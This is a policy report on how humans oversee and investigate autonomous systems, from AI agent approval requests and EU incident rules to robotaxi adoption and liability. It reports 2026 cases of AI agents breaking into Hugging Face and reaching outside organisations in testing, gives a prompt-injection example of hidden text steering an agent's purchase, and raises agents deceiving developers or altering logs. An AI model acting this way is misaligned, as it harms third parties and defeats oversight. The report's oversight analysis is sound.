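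Handover to a person usually takes the form of an approval request. When the agent tries to do something outside its standing permissions, the software pauses it and displays the proposed action. The user can approve, refuse or correct the action, and can often turn off approval requests for actions of that kind.

In the database example, the request might show a command that deletes 4,000 entries. The user can't tell from the command alone whether those customers really are duplicates, and has to know how the agent matched the records, perhaps forty steps earlier. The agent can wait overnight for an answer, so takeover time matters far less than it does in a car. But the user still needs situation awareness, and has to build it from a log.

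Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Users who read every request carefully might also approve most of them, so this figure doesn't show how often users checked. An Anthropic study from February gives clearer evidence that users don't always check each action beforehand. New users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

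The experienced users were still paying attention: they interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when something looked wrong. That may work well for a ten-minute task, but research on vigilance gives little reason to rely on it for a long one.

Neither figure shows how often people approve a harmful request. A company could measure this by occasionally inserting a fake harmful request and counting how many people approve it, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. Without such a test, a safety case that relies on human approval assumes that people will reject harmful requests instead of proving it.

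The workload helps explain why people stop checking. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, each takes 20 seconds to read properly, and one in 1,000 is harmful. The user spends 67 minutes a day reading and finds one harmful request in a working week. Anthropic said in October 2025 that confining its agent to a restricted part of the computer had cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. The same reduction would leave the user in this example with 32 requests a day, or about 11 minutes of reading. The restriction works rather like a car's operating limits, because the agent can act freely inside the boundary but must ask before crossing it.

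Another approach is to ask for human approval only before actions that nobody can undo. In the February study, only 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's programming interface appeared irreversible. However, the software has to recognise these actions in advance, and a step that looks harmless can lead to one. For example, an agent might read a confidential file and then send its contents to someone else.

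Stopping the agent is not always safe either. If it stops halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new system, some payments may appear twice and others not at all. Its minimal risk condition might therefore be the last saved state from which the company can recover.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

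An agent that screens job applicants will therefore have to meet Article 14, but an ordinary programming agent generally won't. The article also doesn't limit how many requests one person may handle or set a minimum share of errors that the person must catch. A provider could give a reviewer a stop button and a clear display, and the reviewer might still approve every request.

### Reporting duties and the 2026 incidents

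| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 after a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Main duties for these systems postponed |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay". The code of practice allows 2 to 15 days, including 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | In force |
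| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's usual one, but the definition of an incident matters more. Under California's SB 53, developers must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. If an agent commits a serious break-in to another company's computers but nobody is hurt, the developer may have to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

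In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, reported a break-in by an AI agent before the agent's developer did. The break-in peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company told law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own models were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

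OpenAI made its public statement sooner after discovering the incident than any of the table's deadlines for a cybersecurity breach would have required. But a deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident doesn't help the developer discover it sooner. Ford had a similar problem when it learned of a crash from social media. For agents, a duty to monitor would probably achieve more than cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to three.

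Anthropic also disclosed that its models had reached three outside organisations during testing. The table shows who looked into these events and with what powers.

| Investigator | Access or powers |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own systems and records |
| OpenAI, with the security company CrowdStrike | OpenAI's own systems and staff |
| METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks | Whatever OpenAI agreed to provide |
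| European Commission | Legal powers to investigate and fine, though lawyers dispute whether they apply |

METR and Redwood had three researchers on site at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR (2026) took no payment, and its review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says so. The researchers also had unusually good access to records of the agents' activity, receiving about 1,300 transcripts. By comparison, the NTSB spent twenty months investigating one car crash, and Uber could not set the limits of its inquiry.

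In October 2026, the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

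Legal experts question whether the Act covers the two incidents, because both happened during testing and the Act has an exemption for research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the exemption does apply, the law has a bad gap. Regulators don't exempt a car from road safety law just because its developer is still testing it, and the organisations affected here were outside the laboratories and had not agreed to take part in any test.

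OpenAI has since set its own deadlines for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, including cases it has no legal duty to report. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer. Outsiders harmed by an agent may therefore wait longest for a full account, although OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating.

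METR wants independent investigations of the worst incidents as well as disclosure. When it called for them, it had documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In November, OpenAI began hosting assessors from METR and three other organisations, under protocols on scope, disputes and publication. This is progress, but access still depends on the company's consent.

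### Which records an investigation needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell et al., 2025) argues that existing incident reports give investigators too little detail because they rely largely on public information. They leave out sensitive records such as an agent's browser history or its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. The paper names three kinds of information that investigators may need. Investigators might use these to find out, for example, why an office agent told to buy paper for under £50 bought a £4,000 printer instead.

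| Record | What it might show |
|---|---|
| Activity logs | The agent read a web page containing hidden text that told it to buy the printer |
| System documentation and access | The developer had changed the model the day before |
| Information about tools | The payment tool had no spending limit |

Each finding would require a different fix, and different companies may hold the records investigators need. The developer has the model, the employer has the agent's instructions, and the payment company knows what its tool allowed. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that both developers and deployers keep certain information and give it to investigators on request. The EU AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

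Investigators can replay an agent's task much as they can replay a car's sensor data, but a language model may respond differently each time. They might therefore run the printer case 100 times with the hidden text and 100 times without it. If the agent bought the printer in 60 of the runs with the text and none of the runs without it, the text was very probably a cause. This test requires the exact model and a saved copy of the web page, because the page's owner may have changed it since. The agent's written reasoning is also useful, but it may not reflect what caused the decision.

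An agent may also be able to alter the evidence. Under Anthropic's policy, once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, analysts should consider whether those systems have manipulated key evidence. A car's software has no comparable reason or opportunity to alter the data in its crash recorder. Companies should therefore store agents' logs where the agents can't change them.

### Which lessons carry over from physical systems?

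Independent investigation is the measure that applies most directly to AI agents. An agent's developer has the same reasons as a carmaker to present an incident favourably, and it has even more control over the evidence. Near-miss reporting also suits agents well, because software can automatically record every attempt by an agent to exceed its permissions. This would reduce the burden that led NHTSA to reject near-miss reporting for cars.

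Developers can also launch software agents in stages, starting with a few customers and narrow permissions. But months of harmless office work provide little evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, and the agents may be given very different tasks once more people use them.

The standard of a careful and competent driver has no equivalent for general AI agents. An employer could give a bookkeeping agent and a careful bookkeeper the same accounts and count the errors each makes. But nobody can say what a careful and competent person would do across every task a general agent might attempt, particularly at a speed and scale no person could match. Regulators could set standards for particular uses, as the EU partly does with its high-risk categories, but they would still need a separate way to judge the underlying model.

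Recalls may work better for agents than for cars, but only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, where it can withdraw or update every copy within hours. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the old version, and no regulator can recall it.

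## Have these barriers slowed adoption, and how do they affect one another?

Problems with risk acceptance, handover and investigation have delayed some autonomous services, most clearly in China in 2026, but it is much harder to show that they have delayed safe services. Robotaxi services are growing in the United States and China, and where adoption is slow, cost and immature technology explain part of the delay. Weak rules have let companies use systems that were not ready.

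### Adoption in late 2026

| Operator | Size | Where | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,000 to 4,500 cars | 15 US metropolitan areas | October |
| Pony AI | 2,768 robotaxis | Mostly China | 30 September |
| WeRide | More than 1,800 vehicles | More than 60 cities in 13 countries | 31 July |
| Apollo Go | 34 million km of autonomous driving in a quarter | 30 cities worldwide | July to October |

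The Waymo row comes from Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026). Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) reports that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. The Chinese figures come from Pony AI's stock exchange announcement, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and two business news reports: 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026) on WeRide, and 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026) on Baidu's Apollo Go.

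Britain is further behind. Baidu began testing in London in July (Salisbury, 2026, *Baidu and Lyft begin London robotaxi testing*), and Pony AI is testing in Manchester. Ministers planned to allow small commercial pilots from 2026 and expect the full framework under the Automated Vehicles Act in late 2027. Shipping has no comparable count of autonomous vessels, and its mandatory international code is not due until 2032.

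### What else could explain the delays?

In the United States, Waymo's fleet was growing slowly before any regulator intervened. Its June recall covered 3,871 driving systems, and by October it had only slightly more cars than that. Herger attributes this to the supply of vehicles. Stumpf adds that Waymo will need more remote staff. In February, Waymo reported having about 70 of them on duty for 3,000 cars. At that ratio, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470. Handover therefore affects the speed of expansion partly through the cost of these staff.

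Demand for driverless rides looks strong, though serving it is expensive. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, a state record, but drove nearly half its miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Several makers of private cars gave up Level 3 systems, reportedly because of cost and weak demand.

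Politics may explain why Waymo's expansion into Washington, D.C., has stalled (Faisal, 2026, *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum*). The same technology already operates in 15 other areas. But politicians may hold up a service because they don't accept the remaining risk, in which case politics and risk acceptance are the same obstacle.

If a regulator delayed 100 million miles of robotaxi driving by six months, the result might be about nine more serious-injury crashes. Waymo drove about that far in the first half of 2026. Over that distance, average drivers would have had about 20 such crashes and Waymo, at its usual rate, about one. If half the delayed miles would have replaced human driving, the delay would lead to about ten crashes by human drivers and avoid about one by robotaxis. This is a generous estimate of the harm. If nearly half the miles are empty, as Hubbard's figure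 suggests, robotaxis could replace that much human driving only if almost every passenger would otherwise have travelled by car.

China offers the best evidence that one company's failure can delay others. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about a hundred Apollo Go cars stopped in the road across parts of Wuhan, and the authorities then suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Another developer, Momenta, received a test licence in Shenzhen only after this freeze (Tessier, 2026, *Robotaxis en Chine*). This is the backlash the York researchers described. But nobody outside the industry can tell whether the freeze delayed safe cars, because China publishes no crash data.

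The freeze did not stop existing companies from growing. Pony AI's robotaxi revenue in the third quarter was 165% higher than a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $68.7 million, and 虎嗅网 reports that its cars cover their running costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen but not the cost of research or of launching in new cities. Liability does not seem to be the constraint. Pony AI says insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025. Insurers would probably charge more if they feared large, unpredictable claims.

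In Britain, the legal timetable directly causes delay, because no company can be authorised under rules that are not yet in force. It may not be the only cause, since Baidu and Pony AI are still learning British roads and would need months of testing even if the framework were complete. Liability is again a poor explanation. In 2018, Parliament made insurers responsible for compensating victims of self-driving vehicles (Burton, Habli and colleagues, *Mind the Gaps*, 2019), yet Britain remains well behind the United States.

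### Ships and inspection robots

In *Is Regulation really the barrier?*, the maritime consultants Payne, Pearson and Stehr argue that the main hurdle is demonstrating that a novel vessel is safe, rather than regulation. They compare commercial shipping, where most rules prescribe a design, with British defence, which has required a risk-based safety argument since 1996. A prescriptive rule might require guardrails at least 1,000 mm above the deck, while a risk-based rule would require the owner to show how they stop people from falling overboard. On a ship with no crew, the prescriptive rule may require rails that protect nobody, but the owner can satisfy the risk-based rule simply by explaining that there is no crew to protect.

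Payne and colleagues identify several reasons why commercial shipping struggles to make this change:

- Many technical rules have no clear link to the hazard they control, so an applicant has to work out their purpose before proposing an alternative.
- The industry has no agreed level of acceptable risk, and countries would interpret "reasonably practicable" differently.
- Nobody has settled how many test scenarios a machine-learning system needs.
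- Each project needs safety specialists, whereas generalists can check a ship against a prescriptive standard.
- Regulators have to trust companies to find and control their own risks.

Their "no" is not firm, because they acknowledge that the existing exemptions suit small departures from the rules but not a wholly new kind of ship, which is a regulatory problem. The paper also relies on professional experience and does not count delayed or refused vessels. Pearson and Stehr are former regulators, and all three authors now sell advice to the industry, so they have some reason to favour an answer that spares regulators and calls for more safety expertise. Still, their conclusion supports the York list, which named assurance as well as regulation. They describe other sectors as better funded, which suggests that a lack of funding is an alternative explanation for shipping's slow progress.

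Officials gave similar answers about inspection robots at a workshop in Manchester on 2 September 2024. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of six British bodies responsible for workplace safety, nuclear power, railways, shipping, the environment and aviation. Common concerns included the right amount of human supervision, testing, and the lack of benchmarks. The group that discussed railway robots said missing standards complicate approval.

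The workshop participants wanted evidence that a human operator can intervene and that a robot can cope when nobody does. Both demands can be met, but doing so is expensive. One of their cases was a robot that photographs a room containing radioactive material. If it breaks down inside, someone would have to enter the room to retrieve it, which the robot was meant to prevent.

The workshop is weak evidence about what has slowed adoption, because the organisers asked about assurance but did not ask participants to compare it with cost or demand. It does show that regulators in very different fields regard handover as an unresolved problem.

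### When nobody has to say yes

The York definition of a critical barrier also covers cases where an unsafe system is released because the rules gave no grounds to refuse it. Uber's testing in Tempe is the clearest fatal example, because no outside body had to judge the company's precautions acceptable before its cars used public roads.

Waymo's trouble on freeways is a milder and more recent case. The company restricted freeway driving in June 2026 after its cars entered closed construction zones. By November it was again carrying passengers on freeways in five areas, and three of its cars drove into a work zone. NHTSA does not have to approve a repair before a company resumes service, so the judgement that the cars were ready was mainly Waymo's. California could have intervened earlier, because companies need its permits, and it eventually did. Its order did not apply in Arizona, Florida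 or Texas, where Waymo stopped its freeway service voluntarily.

Compensation law can also encourage employers to replace an employee with a more dangerous machine. Burton and colleagues explain this with English law, in which an employer usually has to pay when an employee negligently injures someone at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A machine is not a legal person and cannot be negligent, so someone injured by the machine has to prove that the employer was at fault, for example in choosing or maintaining it.

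Suppose a warehouse's forklift drivers injure visitors, and the claims cost the company £20,000 a year. Autonomous forklifts would cause £40,000 of harm a year, but victims could recover only a quarter of it from the company. The company's bill would fall to £10,000 even though the harm had doubled, and victims would have to bear the other £30,000 or claim it from the manufacturer.

A claim against the manufacturer is often difficult too. British product liability law does not require proof of fault, but Burton and colleagues think it probably excludes software delivered over the internet. The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose after the sale, which could cover behaviour that the machine learned in use. Burton and colleagues propose making the user of an autonomous system liable for it as an employer is for an employee. The warehouse would then pay the full £40,000 and have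 a reason to keep its drivers until the machines improved.

It is hard to say which failure is more common, because nobody keeps a list of safe systems that regulators delayed or unsafe ones that they could not refuse. Public evidence probably understates the harm from delay, because nobody connects the ordinary car crashes that result with the delay, while an unsafe release can produce a victim, a news report and an investigation. But unsafe releases also cause delay, as Wuhan shows, so giving regulators more power to refuse unsafe systems may speed up the adoption of safe ones.

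### How the barriers affect one another

Incidents can change an estimate of risk within days. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway, and on 6 November another tried to drive round a Highway Patrol vehicle that was controlling traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, according to IT之家's *加州禁令引发连锁反应，Waymo暂停全美Robotaxi高速公路服务* (2026). The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted in Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026). It will lift the ban only when Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

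Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, so a crash rate would not have changed. The regulator was responding to a repeated fault, which can be strong evidence. Suppose an official had been 90% confident that Waymo had solved the problem after the spring incidents. If it had, there might be a 2% chance of another such event that autumn, and if it had not, a 50% chance. After the event, confidence that the problem was solved should fall to

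(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 26%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a few harmless incidents can justify withdrawing permission that millions of miles had seemed to support.

Handover affects the estimate of risk when a developer assumes that a person will rescue a stranded car. In Wuhan, one passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. The passenger waited ten, then reached an agent through the emergency button and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that another passenger said the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

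A company might reasonably assume in its safety case that help arrives late for 5% of stopped cars. If 100 cars stop on different days, five wait too long in a live lane. But if all 100 stop in the same hour and the company has ten rescue crews, perhaps 90 do. The 5% figure would have understated the risk because it was based on breakdowns happening separately. The passengers' accounts are anecdotes, and police reported no injuries, but the accounts describe the kind of evidence that would test such an assumption.

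Missing data then leave both the risk and the handover problem unresolved. Police preliminarily found a system fault. The agent who spoke to the first passenger blamed the network, 凤凰网科技 reported a cloud system failure, and an industry source suggested that the cars had stopped deliberately after a safety check. In April the city's transport bureau promised to publish its findings. FintecDaily reported that by early September Apollo Go had resumed service in some outlying districts but had still not disclosed the cause or any repairs.

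Each explanation leads to a different estimate of how likely it is to happen again. A network failure could also have cut passengers off from staff, and a shortage of rescue crews would need a different remedy. Baidu is now testing cars in London, so British officials need the answer too. They may have received it privately, but the public and rival companies cannot learn from it.

### Assurance needs deployment, and deployment needs assurance

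Regulators want evidence of how a system performs in real use before they allow it to be used. Burton and colleagues illustrate this problem with AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends treatment for sepsis. The best test would be to follow its advice and compare the results with those of standard care. But the advice might harm patients, and doctors may refuse to follow a recommendation they consider unwise.

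Researchers have instead tested the software on old patient records. It uses 48 measurements to place a patient in one of 750 states, and recommends one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of blood pressure drugs for each four-hour period. Researchers estimate how patients would have done under those recommendations by looking at patients whose doctors happened to make the same choices.

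Few patients' records match the software's recommendations for long. If doctors agreed with the software in half of the six four-hour periods in a day, on average, only about 10,000 × 0.5⁶ = 156 of 10,000 patients would have received the recommended treatment all day. After two days, there would be two or three. Statistical methods can extract more from the other records, but only with further assumptions. The records also omit things that doctors see at the bedside. For example, a doctor might hold back fluid because a patient already looks waterlogged, but the software would have no data on the patient's appearance.

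Waymo faces an easier version of the problem. California's ban covers driverless testing on freeways as well as passenger service, so the company cannot show that its repair works by running empty cars there. It is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists in the driver's seat. These tests suit the fault because a specialist can see the car heading for a closed lane and take over before it enters, whereas a sepsis patient's outcome becomes clear only after treatment.

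The usual solution is to start with a small deployment and relax the limits as evidence accumulates. Burton and colleagues recommend this, Utah's prescription pilot does it, and Apollo Go's return to the outskirts of Wuhan looks similar. But operating on quiet suburban roads shows little about how a system will perform in the city centre, so each expansion still goes beyond the evidence. Someone also has to accept the risk of the first deployment with no operating record. Sharing evidence would help, but Payne and colleagues complain that commercial secrecy hides what a successful application for an autonomous vessel looks like, so applicants cannot build on one another's work.

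### Do the barriers have common causes?

Burton and colleagues offer a theory that could explain these connections. They describe three gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Who or what suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | A complete specification of what the designers intend | Nobody has defined acceptable safety fully |
| Responsibility | A person with enough control and knowledge to deserve blame | Nobody is morally accountable for the harm |
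| Liability | A party that the law requires to pay | The victim bears the loss |

They trace all three to an unpredictable environment, a complex and unpredictable system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A self-driving car in a city encounters situations that its designers did not foresee. The designers could not specify how it should behave in them and may not deserve blame if it behaves wrongly, and a court may find no fault on which to base damages.

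The theory explains the California case well. Road crews change the layout of a freeway overnight, so no specification can list every closure, and some omissions are discovered only in service. The theory explains Wuhan's handover problem less fully. Moving decisions from drivers to software turned people into rescuers, but the number of rescuers on duty depends on staffing and cost.

Complexity may have made the Wuhan failure hard to diagnose, but it does not explain the missing data, because a company can still publish what it knows. Cruise already had video of its car dragging a woman and left the dragging out of its report. In such cases, data is missing because the company holding it can lose by sharing it.

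The theory also doesn't fully explain adoption. Burton and colleagues say the gaps hinder useful technology, but they also argue that the liability gap encourages employers to adopt machines too readily. Both can be true if employers welcome lower liability while the public and regulators hold back, though the paper has no adoption figures to test this. Robotaxis have spread to dozens of cities, even though their unpredictable environment should slow them more than robots in a mapped inspection room. Investment and demand probably explain much of this.

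A better specification might have kept Waymo's cars out of the construction zone, but getting Apollo Go to publish the cause of the Wuhan failure would take a legal duty to disclose.
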